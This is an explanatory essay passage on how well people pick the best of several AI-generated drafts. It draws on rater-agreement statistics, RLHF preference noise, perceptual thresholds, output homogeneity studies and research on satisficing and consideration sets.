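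Percent agreement also includes matches that are due to luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for these:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would match if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. The students chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and no preference 20%, so their chance agreement is 0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20², or 36%, and kappa is 0.36. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40 because they use a weighted version, which counts A against "no preference" as a smaller disagreement than A against B.

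Kappa can be near zero even when people almost always agree. Suppose two readers each reject five of 100 letters as unfit to send, and no letter is rejected by both. They agree on 90 letters. Two people who each rejected 5% of the letters at random would agree on 90.5 on average, so kappa is −0.05. The readers' agreement is high almost entirely because both accept nearly everything, so it is very little evidence of whether they can recognise a bad letter. This problem doesn't arise with pairs shown in random order, where chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. An agreement of 68% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.36.

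Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but it works for any number of people, allows for missing answers, and can treat some disagreements as larger than others. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Removing the items on which people disagreed makes either statistic misleading. When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the most disputed pairs, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64. They take this as a sign that the remaining data are of high quality, but kappa would also have risen if the disagreements had been pure chance.

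Published agreement rates vary widely. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people comparing outputs for its InstructGPT model agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its own researchers and its paid raters. Both companies were doing early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. For *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students judge 300 pairs of answers to questions based on Chinese university subjects. Any two students agreed on 77–80% of the pairs, with a tie counted as a separate judgment.

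*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the highest agreement. Nine people scored 300 answers written by a version of GPT-2, a very small and old language model, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.97. By the formula above, that means agreeing on about 92% of pairs.

Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) found low agreement in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, where five political science students compared short AI-written replies to Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.33 for the students' rankings. Five unrelated rankings give an average W of 0.2, so the average correlation between two students' rankings was only about 0.16, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 55% of pairs. True agreement was probably higher, because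 each student saw each reply only two or three times.

Part of this spread comes from differences between the tasks. Many of the questions in Tiwari's study were about facts or mathematics, where an answer can simply be wrong. Kronfeld and colleagues asked students which reply was more convincing, more emotional or more likely to be shared. The students agreed least about sharing, which depends most on the audience.

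The other part comes from how different the outputs are. Jin and colleagues chose varied answers from 65 models of very different sizes, while the replies about Ukraine all came from one model and were meant to be no longer than 35 words. This difference alone can change agreement a lot. Suppose the tenant's errors keep their standard deviation of about 9 points. She agrees with herself on 68% of pairs when the drafts' quality has its original spread of 10 points, 57% when the spread is halved, and 81% when it is doubled.

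So a person's reliability varies with the options they compare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI model chose 15 of 100 pairs for each participant, picking those in which the personal details made the largest difference, so agreement on ordinary pairs might well be lower than 68%. Sixteen drafts from one model and one request are probably more like the replies about Ukraine than the answers from 65 models. A retest should therefore use pairs from the same source as the options the selector will see.

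### Error, taste and preferences formed on the spot

If several people judge the same pairs and each also takes a retest, we can separate random error from differences in taste. Suppose two tenants each have a reliability of 0.54 and agree with each other on 60% of pairs. The formula gives a correlation of 0.31 between their impressions. If their tastes were identical, noise would still lower this correlation to 0.54. Dividing 0.31 by 0.54 gives a correlation of 0.58 between their tastes, so they do want somewhat different letters. The distinction matters because averaging over several judges reduces random error but also averages away individual differences in taste.

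Kronfeld and colleagues conclude that the students' rankings of the replies agreed more than chance would explain, and that each student applied stable standards, since 83–89% of a student's choices fit that student's own ranking. Stable standards combined with the apparently low agreement between students would suggest that their tastes differed. However, the researchers built each ranking from the same choices they then compared with it, and with only two or three comparisons per reply, even random choices would fit such a ranking fairly well. The students' choices fit better than random ones in 34 of 45 tests, so the students were not just guessing, but these tests don't measure how often they would have repeated their choices.

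A small pilot study in *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that tastes are hard for others to judge. People talked with an AI about emotional topics and marked which of two responses they preferred. Three outsiders then read seven of the conversations and tried to predict these preferences. The best was right 72% of the time and the worst 50%, which is no better than guessing.

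A third possibility, besides error and taste, is that the tenant has no preference until someone asks her. She may never have considered whether her letter should be firm or friendly. If the first draft mentions the landlord's legal duties, she starts looking for firmness, and if it mentions how long she has lived there, she starts looking for warmth. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate.

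Answers that people give without having any preference are called non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much of the human feedback used in RLHF is of these two kinds. They examined two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talk with language models and score the responses. In PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They used software to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

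These rates are hard to interpret. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences in each dataset. If differences are normally distributed, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation however noisy people are, so a rate near a third is partly due to the cutoff. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses. In the others, the person may have given different scores because one response was better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. An appendix reports 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, using a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

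In 44 cases, someone gave different scores to the same response by the same model to the same message. One person wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes such as not reading the response, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

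But the researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how often people gave the same response the same score, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how common they are. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers counted an inconsistency as a non-attitude if they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about that kind of content, so it's unsurprising that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings ended up in this group.

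PluriHarms is a better test of constructed preferences because it includes three pairs of requests that one of the researchers judged to differ only in wording. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating also fell from 80 to 65 between those two versions. Random error would mostly cancel out in an average over 91 people, so either the wording affected many of them in the same way or they saw a real difference that the researcher did not.

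Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent people reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. However, they measured consistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much they varied overall. Someone who considers one breach of privacy trivial and another serious would count as inconsistent, even if she would give the same ratings again tomorrow. The people with less variation rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter changed the verdicts by removing people who were more lenient, some of whom may have been consistent.

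One objection the paper considers is that better statistical models can already handle noisy raters. The researchers reply that such models don't distinguish answers that contain no preference from answers that depend on the wording, although only the first kind is worthless. Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings, but they answer that errors caused by wording or order don't. They reject inattention as a full explanation because inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks. They accept that retesting costs money, but point out that even a small sample of repeats is useful. They also concede that RLHF may become less important, and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are or how much they affect the trained models.

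They also agree that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. They accept that preferring A to B in 75% of contexts can count as a weak preference. For the tenant, that would justify using the standard model of quality plus error, provided the contexts vary at random.

In a selection step, the AI writes the drafts and decides their order, so it can often shape what the selector prefers. If a tenant is choosing among sixteen drafts of a letter and fifteen are firm, she may come to judge letters by their firmness and so pick a firm one. An ordinary retest with the same drafts would show that she is consistent, but she has less control than that result suggests, because a different set of drafts would have given her a different preference. Repeating some pairs after showing her a different set of drafts, or describing the same drafts in other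 words, can reveal this. If her choices change much more than in an ordinary retest, she is forming her preferences on the spot. A standard that shifts in this way can also produce preference cycles.

### Consistent but wrong

A retest detects only errors that change from one occasion to the next, so a consistent selector can still be a poor judge. In Tiwari's study, two small language models scored the same 300 answers as the nine people, three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Both were far more consistent than the participants who compared answers written from their own personal details. But their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average.

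People can also be consistently wrong, and a retest can't distinguish consistent bias from good judgment. Most of the students who picked the worse of two drones from pictures would probably have picked it again the next day, because they preferred its conventional shape.

To see how misleading a retest can be, suppose the tenant likes long letters, although with full information she would not care about length. Suppose also that quality contributes 100 to the variance of her impressions, length 100 and random error 50. Each letter's length is the same on both occasions, so it counts towards her apparent reliability, which is 200/250, or 0.8. She agrees with herself on about 80% of pairs, which suggests that she picks the better letter 85% of the time. But only 100/250 of the variance comes from quality, so her true reliability is 0.4 and she picks the better letter 72% of the time. Her gain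 from sixteen drafts is about 11 points, rather than the 16 we would expect from the retest.

Whether a stable habit is an error depends on whose standard counts. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Her reading is a matter of taste if she is choosing for herself, but a bias if she is choosing for people who want support. Retests will not reveal this bias, because she reads the word the same way each time.

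The tenant can find such errors by comparing her quick choices with better-informed ones. For about a dozen pairs of letters, she could spend half an hour on each pair, checking what her lease says about repairs and working out how her landlord would react to each letter. The share of these pairs in which her quick choice matches her considered one is a direct estimate of how often she picks the better letter. If that share is well below what the retest predicts, she has a stable bias.

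## Checking whether the options can be told apart

An error of 9 points rarely leads the tenant to choose the worse letter when the two are 50 points apart, but it makes her choice nearly random when they are only 2 points apart. The effect of her noise therefore depends on how large it is relative to the differences between the options. Psychologists describe this relationship with the just-noticeable difference, the quality gap at which a person picks the better of two options 75% of the time.

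### From lifted weights to letters

In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Weber had people lift pairs of weights and say which was heavier. The smallest difference they noticed was a roughly constant fraction of the weight, so someone who can just tell 103 grams from 100 needs about 206 grams to tell it from 200. In 1860 Gustav Fechner treated these smallest differences as equal steps and counted them to measure how strong a sensation was.

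There is no sharp boundary, however, between the differences people notice and the ones they miss. Under Thurstone's law, the chance of picking the better option rises smoothly from 50% as the gap grows, and the 75% threshold is a convention, halfway between guessing and certainty. Since three quarters of the standard normal curve lies below 0.67,

just-noticeable difference = 0.67 × 1.41 × τ ≈ 0.95 × τ

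The tenant's errors have a standard deviation τ of about 9.3 points, so her just-noticeable difference is about 8.9 points, or 0.89σ. She still picks the better letter 63% of the time when the gap between two letters is half that size, and 91% of the time when it is twice that size.

In 1956 Duncan Luce worked out what follows if people can't detect differences below some threshold. Suppose someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and is given 401 cups that go from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, meaning that she can be indifferent between A and B and between B and C but not between A and C. Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. Each option has a value, and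 the person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than the threshold.

This causes trouble for anyone who shortens a list by removing drafts that look the same. Suppose three letters have qualities of 70, 64 and 58, and the tenant can't see differences smaller than 9 points. If she starts with the 64 and discards every letter she can't tell from it, she loses both of the others, including the best. If she starts with the 70, she discards the 64 and keeps the 58.

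### The gap between the best two drafts

With sixteen drafts, the best is on average 17.7 points better than the mean and the second-best 12.8 points better. The gap between them averages 4.8 points (0.48σ), a little over half the tenant's just-noticeable difference. In about five sets out of six, the gap is below her threshold. If she had to choose between the best two drafts, she would pick the better one about 63% of the time.

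The gap between the two best drafts also shrinks as the list grows, averaging 11.3 points with two drafts, 7.3 with four and 3.6 with a hundred. This is a large part of why the hit rate falls on long lists even when the selector judges each draft as well as before. She can still tell good drafts from bad ones, because the best and worst of sixteen are about four just-noticeable differences apart. In a list of that length, the fourth-best draft is on average the first that is noticeably worse than the best.

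### Why similar drafts reduce the gain twice

When drafts are more alike in quality, their spread σ is smaller. The tenant's accuracy a also falls, because her errors stay the same size. Her gain is a × σ × m(k), so it shrinks for both reasons. If the spread halves from 10 points to 5, her accuracy drops from 0.73 to 0.47 and her gain from sixteen drafts drops from 12.9 points to 4.2, about a third of what it was. She would need to read more than 20 million drafts of this kind to gain 12.9 points again. When her errors are much larger than the spread, halving the spread cuts the gain to about a quarter.

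Drafts in the same set often share features that affect their quality. For example, the AI may threaten legal action in all sixteen letters, and if this is a poor approach, all sixteen are worse for it. Suppose the shared features account for a proportion c of the variance in quality, which makes c the correlation between the qualities of two drafts in the same set. The tenant can't select on these features, because every draft has them. The remaining variance is (1 − c) × σ², so the spread within the set shrinks to σ × √(1 − c).

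| Correlation between drafts (c) | Spread within the set | Tenant's accuracy (a) | Picks the better of two | Gain from sixteen drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 0.73 | 76% | 12.9 points |
| 0.5 | 7.1 points | 0.60 | 71% | 7.6 points |
| 0.75 | 5 points | 0.47 | 66% | 4.2 points |
| 0.9 | 3.2 points | 0.32 | 60% | 1.8 points |

### How alike AI outputs are

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each language model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The researchers scored how similar the responses were using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Identical texts score 1, and responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average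 similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

A similarity score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repetition than it looks, because any two letters about the same broken boiler will score far higher than a letter and a recipe. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Nobody collected human responses for comparison.

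Schaeffer and colleagues also asked fifteen newer models for metaphors about time and had another model label what each response compared time to. The label was a river for 80.5% of the 750 responses, and for 85% of those that gave a single metaphor. Someone choosing among sixteen such metaphors would therefore expect about fourteen to be rivers. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so most sets of options should be more varied.

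People may not see the similarity that the software measures. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people rate 90 pairs of responses from Jiang's dataset on a scale from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). Three people rated each pair. A day later they rated the same pairs again, this time rating similarity in meaning and in form separately. The embedding scores correlated only 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, and 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. One pair scored 0.85 on embedding similarity, but people gave it an average of 2 out of 5.

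To check the raters, the study included some pairs that consisted of the same response twice. These got the top rating in 46 of 48 judgments and a 4 in the other two. Each person also rated three pairs a second time in the same session, with the two responses in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than one point. Raters agreed much less with each other about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37), so two drafts that look interchangeable to one tenant may look quite different to another.

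Qiu and colleagues then compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures, such as wording, grammar, layout and emotional tone. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while responses from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. These were fairly small models with downloadable weights, and the largest systems may behave differently. If the trend holds for them too, a set of drafts from one model offers less choice than it did two years ago, and combining drafts from several models has become more worthwhile.

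Readers barely notice some of the differences between models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that could tell which of five chat models had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did almost as well after they shuffled the words, so much of the difference was in vocabulary. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*, the researchers themselves were right only 60–70% of the time when choosing between two models. The models were from 2024, and recognising an author is a different task from judging quality. Still, adding a second model may change the vocabulary of the drafts without giving the tenant a choice she cares about.

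None of these similarity scores can be used as c in the formula, because they don't measure how much the texts differ in quality. Two letters may be identical except that one gives the wrong date for the breakdown, while a friendly letter and a firm one may be equally effective. To find the spread in quality, one has to ask the selector to judge the texts.

### What ties reveal

Websites that let people compare chatbots usually allow a tie as well as a winner, but the published rates of ties vary too much to show how often people can't tell two responses apart. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people who each talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and then compared them. Ties made up 10% of the comparisons when the question was which model was better overall, and 65% when it was about trust, ethics and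 safety.

Since the participants had seen the same conversations for both questions, the tie rate must depend heavily on the question. Most everyday chats probably raise no ethical issue, so there is little to compare. The low tie rate for the overall winner doesn't prove that people perceived real differences. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, and people who have just spent several minutes on a comparison may feel that they ought to choose one.

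On Chatbot Arena, a public site of this kind, voters can also answer that both responses are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed its votes from 2023 and 2024, when about 19% were ties and 17% were "both are bad". For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties held steady. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat too. People were raising their standards without getting better or worse at comparing, so a test of whether someone can tell options apart should count ties separately from "both are bad" votes.

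Researchers disagree about whether ties mean that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found tie rates of 30–40% in three Arena datasets. Ties were about a third more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, but hardly more likely when two models had similar ratings. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties cluster where models are close. The tie rate there was about 21%, and the median was about 11%.

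Part of the conflict may come from what each researcher counted. Adding the "both are bad" votes to the ties gives a draw rate of about 30–40%, and people would cast those votes on hard questions whether or not the models were close. Even without those votes, a tie compares only two responses, which may not reflect how close the models are overall. A weak model and a strong one will both name the capital of France correctly, and two equally strong models can write very different letters.

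For open-ended requests, a near-even split can also hide strong preferences. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses and found that the judges often disagreed. If half prefer one response and half prefer the other, the pair looks like a tie on average, even though each person may easily tell the two apart.

### Whether confusing similar options matters

If two letters are nearly equal, the tenant loses almost nothing by sending the worse one, so for that single choice it hardly matters whether she can tell them apart. If she had only the best two of sixteen drafts left, her errors would lower her result by about 1.3 points on average, because she mostly confuses them when the gap is small. But when she chooses from the whole set, her noise lowers her result by 4.8 points, mainly because she sometimes picks a draft from further down the list.

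The argument also implies that the tenant's choice added very little to the letter's quality, though the letter may be excellent. If the sixteen letters differ by only a point or so, even someone who chose without error would gain less than 2 points over picking at random, and the tenant gains about 0.2.

Small losses also add up when one choice builds on another. Suppose the AI revises the letter twenty times, each time offering two versions that are 2 points apart, and continues from the one the tenant picks. Someone who always picked the better version would end up 20 points ahead of someone who picked at random. The tenant, who picks the better version 56% of the time, would end up only about 2.4 points ahead. If both versions also become more threatening each time, by too little for her to notice, she may finish with a letter she would have rejected at the start, like the coffee drinker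 who moves along the row of cups.

Finally, options that look equal may differ in ways that matter. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 were answers to a request for an example of a linear graph, which is a row of points with a line between each point and the next. One answer defined it correctly, but the other said that every point has two connections, which is false for the points at the ends, including those in its own example. In Jiang's dataset, 25 people had given the correct answer an average rating of 3.2 out of 5 and the incorrect one 3.9. Most readers seem to have missed this difference in quality, which is large for a student who needs the definition.

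### A test with blind pairs and duplicates

Someone setting up a selection step can use about fifty pairs to check whether the selector can tell the options apart. The pairs should come from the sets the selector will see in practice, and should be shown in random order without model names or labels such as "recommended". For each pair, the selector says whether she prefers the left letter, prefers the right one, or sees no difference. She can also be asked separately whether either letter is good enough to send.

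About ten of the pairs should be controls, in which the two letters are equally good by design. Exact copies are useful for checking attention but not for much else, since people recognise them at once and don't need to judge their quality. Better controls are two versions of one letter with changes that the selector has agreed don't matter, such as a different greeting or different paragraph breaks. If she often reports a preference between these, many of her preferences between real drafts are probably empty too. A rough correction is

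share of pairs she can't tell apart = "no difference" rate on real pairs / "no difference" rate on controls

For example, if she sees no difference in 16 of 40 real pairs and 8 of 10 controls, the estimate is that she can't tell apart 40% / 80%, or half, of the real pairs. This assumes that she treats pairs she can't tell apart the same way as the controls. With only ten controls, the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so it helps to pool results from several people.

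Duplicates can also measure her accuracy directly if she scores letters one at a time. A few letters appear twice, far enough apart that she doesn't recognise them. The two scores for the same letter differ only because of noise, while the scores for different letters differ because of both noise and quality, so

a² = 1 − (average squared difference between copies) / (average squared difference between different letters)

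If copies typically differ by 13 points and different letters by 19, her reliability is 1 − 169/361, or 0.53.

Testing whether one model's drafts are better than another's takes more comparisons. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference, Lee gives the number as about 2.63/δ², where δ is how far the true win rate is from 0.5. Detecting a 75% win rate takes about 42 comparisons and detecting a 60% win rate takes about 263, not counting ties. A test of fifty pairs that finds no winner is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

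Whenever the selector answers "no difference", she can also say which letter she would send if she had to choose. She can then spend half an hour on each of a dozen of these pairs, as in the check for stable biases. If she finds clear differences and her forced picks match her careful judgments more than half the time, her quick impressions contain information that her "no difference" answers left out. If she finds clear differences but her forced picks match no more than half the time, she needs more time or better ways to judge, and further drafts will help her little until she has them. If she still can't find a difference after half an hour, the drafts really are close, and the AI needs to produce more varied ones.

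## Finding out how many options people examine

If the tenant receives sixteen drafts, reads five and sends the best of those, her expected gain is 0.73 × 10 × m(5), or 8.5 points, compared with 12.9 points for reading all sixteen. The k in the formula for selection gain must therefore be the number of drafts she reads, which may be much smaller than the number she receives.

### Consideration sets

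Marketing researchers face this problem when they study shoppers, who seriously evaluate only a few of the similar products on a shelf, called their consideration set. *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets* (Hauser and Wernerfelt, 1990) explains the set's size as a rational trade-off between how much each additional brand improves the expected choice and the effort of evaluating it.

The tenant can make the same trade-off. If she thinks reading another letter is worth the effort only when it adds at least half a point to her expected gain, she should stop after eight, because a ninth would add only 0.4 points. If the spread in quality falls from 10 points to 5, she should stop after three. So a person who reads only a few of sixteen similar drafts isn't necessarily being lazy.

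Hauser and Wernerfelt also distinguish the decision to evaluate a brand from the decision to keep considering it. The tenant might open twelve drafts, dismiss nine after a sentence or two and compare only the other three, so the number she examined could be counted as either twelve or three.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed that people go through options one at a time and take the first that meets some standard. He called this satisficing. For example, the tenant might read from the top of the list and send the first letter she thinks is in the best quarter. She would read four letters on average, whether the AI had written sixteen or a hundred.

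Her expected gain would be 9.3 points, compared with 7.5 if she decided in advance to read four letters and send the best. The satisficer gains more because she stops early when she is lucky and keeps reading when she isn't. If she raises her standard to the best tenth, she reads about eight of the sixteen letters and gains about 11.8 points, over 90% of what she would gain by reading them all.

Satisficing does much worse by hit rate. With her standard set at the best quarter, she sends the draft that would have looked best to her out of all sixteen only about a third of the time, because she usually stops before reaching it. If her standard stays the same, showing her more drafts changes almost nothing, because she almost never gets to them.

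### Screening by one feature at a time

People can also shorten a list without reading everything on it. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky described a rule called elimination by aspects, in which a person drops every option that falls short on the most important feature, then does the same for the next feature. *Elimination by aspects*, a short explanation of the rule, gives the example of a traveller who drops all hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews, until one is left.

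A strength in one feature can't make up for a weakness in another. A two-star hotel on the beach with wonderful reviews is eliminated in the first round, even if the traveller would have liked it best.

How often this happens depends on what share of the letters each cut removes. Suppose a letter's quality is the sum of two equally important and unrelated features, clarity and tone, and the tenant can judge both at a glance without error. She wants to narrow sixteen letters down to about four.

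| How she shortens the list | Letters left on average | Chance of discarding the best letter |
|---|---|---|
| Drops letters below average in clarity | 8 | 6% |
| Drops letters below average in clarity, then those below average in tone | 4 | 12% |
| Keeps only the clearest quarter | 4 | 24% |
| Keeps four at random | 4 | 75% |

Two mild cuts are safer than one harsh cut, because the best letter is usually above average in both features but often isn't outstanding in both. All of these cuts are much better than reading four letters at random. Screening on a feature that doesn't affect quality is no better than dropping letters at random. If length doesn't matter and the tenant drops the longer half of the drafts, her expected gain falls from 12.9 points to 10.4, the same as if the AI had written only eight.

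### Evidence from sums and snacks

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's idea using options with an objective value. Each option was an amount of money written out in words as a chain of additions and subtractions, so finding its value took effort but did not depend on taste. In one experiment, 22 students chose from 10, 20 or 40 such sums, with no time limit, and could win the amount they picked.

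| Options shown | Missed the best, short sums | Missed the best, long sums | Average loss, short sums | Average loss, long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $0.41 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $1.10 | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $2.30 | $7.12 |

The loss here is the difference between the best prize in the set and the one the student picked. The best prize tends to be larger in a larger set, so a greater loss doesn't necessarily mean that the student won less. Given the distribution from which the researchers drew the prizes, the best of 40 should be worth about $5.40 more than the best of 10. With long sums, the average loss grew by $5.43, so the students seem to have gained almost nothing from the thirty extra options. With short sums, the loss grew by only $1.89, so they kept most of the benefit. These estimates are rough because the researchers used only twelve sets of prizes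 of each size, and the actual difference between the best prizes could have been a few dollars higher or lower.

A student who misses the best sum may have miscalculated it or never looked at it. To find out which, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students, who could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. Only the selection they held at a random moment counted, and they learned which moment afterwards. This gave them a reason to always keep the best option found so far selected. In about 90% of rounds, students never switched to a lower sum.

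People who look at everything and make large errors would often switch to something worse. When the researchers fitted a model of such people to the data, it needed implausibly large errors and still predicted better choices from large, complicated sets than the students made. The students therefore probably missed most of the better prizes because they never worked out what those prizes were worth. In a selection step, giving people better ways to judge each option won't help with options they never reach.

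The students' stopping points fit Simon's account fairly well. With long sums, they tended to stop once they had found about $6.40 in a set of 10, $10 in a set of 20 and $10.80 in a set of 40. A single standard for each type of set matched about 78% of their decisions to stop or continue with long sums, and 86% with short sums. The standard rose with the number of options. In the researchers' model of ideal search, it depends only on the effort of looking and the distribution of prizes, so a longer list gives no reason to be pickier. In practice, a longer list may lead people to read more than they otherwise would.

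Eye tracking gives a more direct count. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose a snack from pictures of 4, 9 or 16. On average they looked at 3.3 of 4 snacks, 4.9 of 9 and 5.5 of 16. The students had rated all the snacks beforehand, and their first pass over the pictures included the highest-rated one 68% of the time in sets of 4 and 43% in sets of 16.

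The students were fairly good at choosing among the snacks they saw, picking the best of them 76% of the time in the smallest sets and 69% in the largest. Reutskaja and colleagues report that the chosen snack was 71% of the way from the average rating to the highest in sets of four, 58% in sets of nine and 50% in sets of sixteen. The distance from average to highest grows with k, and multiplying each percentage by m(k) gives selection gains of about 0.73σ, 0.86σ and 0.88σ, if the ratings are roughly normal. The students therefore did slightly better with more snacks, although going from nine to sixteen hardly helped. They gained about as much from sixteen snacks as an error-free selector would from three.

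The time limit was severe, but people can leave options unexamined even without one. In *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, 2021), 49 participants chose from 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks and could take as long as they liked. The share of snacks they looked at fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each added snack, or roughly 41 points between the smallest and largest sets, so they can't have looked at much more than 21 of the 36 on average. Larger sets didn't make them worse at choosing from the snacks they had seen. They picked the highest-rated of those 84% of the time, whatever the size of the set.

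The results also show that strict satisficing is too simple. A satisficer who stops before the end should choose the last option she looked at, but Thomas and colleagues found that people did so in only about 44% of such cases, and often went back to an option they had seen earlier. In both snack experiments, people became more likely to stop as time passed and as the best snack they had seen got better, with no sharp threshold for either.

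These figures may not apply to letters, because snacks are easy to recognise. The participants in the later experiment saw each of 80 snacks dozens of times, so they could scan for a favourite, and they did look at highly rated snacks more often than at others. Nobody can spot the best letter about a boiler at a glance, so the long sums are probably a better guide to what the tenant would do.

### Position effects

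If people stop before examining every option, their choice depends on where they start. *A Satisficing Choice Model* includes this effect in its account of how shoppers choose. If the tenant reads from the top and sends the first letter that seems to be in the best quarter, she sends the top letter 25% of the time and the sixteenth less than 1% of the time, even if the letters in every position are equally good on average.

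About half of the 76 students in Caplin's second experiment searched mainly from top to bottom, and these students did worse when the best sum was further down. When the sums were long, they often skipped some. In another experiment, with 20 sums of different lengths, students tended to start with the short ones as well as the ones at the top. A tenant who searched this way would be less likely to start with a draft that was long and near the bottom of the list, however good it was.

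On Reutskaja's three-second displays, people chose the middle snack of nine about 60% more often than average, and each of the middle four of sixteen about 25% more often. The researchers had participants look at a cross in the centre before every set, which explains why they started looking there. Placement mattered more than the number of snacks. The chosen snack was 91% of the way from average to best in the quarter of sets where the better snacks happened to be where a person usually looked, and 30% of the way in the quarter where the worse snacks were there.

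Thomas and colleagues found that position affected where people looked but had no clear effect on what they chose. Their participants had unlimited time and could take in a snack at a glance, so a poor position delayed them from seeing a snack but didn't stop them from seeing it. Position should matter most when options take long to evaluate and people are in a hurry, as is generally the case when someone chooses among AI-written documents. Shuffling the drafts for each reader prevents position from consistently favoring any one draft, but it doesn't make people read more of them.

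### Dividing a fixed amount of attention

Someone with limited time can look at many options briefly or at a few carefully, a choice researchers call the breadth-depth dilemma. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple version in which each option has an unknown success rate and a person has a fixed number of trials. She must divide the trials among the options before seeing any results, and then picks the option that looks best.

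Suppose an option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and a person picks an option after a fixed number of trials. With four trials, trying four options once each leads to a pick with an expected success rate of 65%, while trying two options twice each leads to 61%. A single success is already good evidence, and trying more options makes it likelier that at least one succeeds. With a hundred trials, it is better to repeat trials on fewer options. If the person tries a hundred options once each, about fifty succeed and the person can't tell them apart, so the pick has an expected success rate of 67%. Trying only ten of them, ten times each, raises this to 87%.

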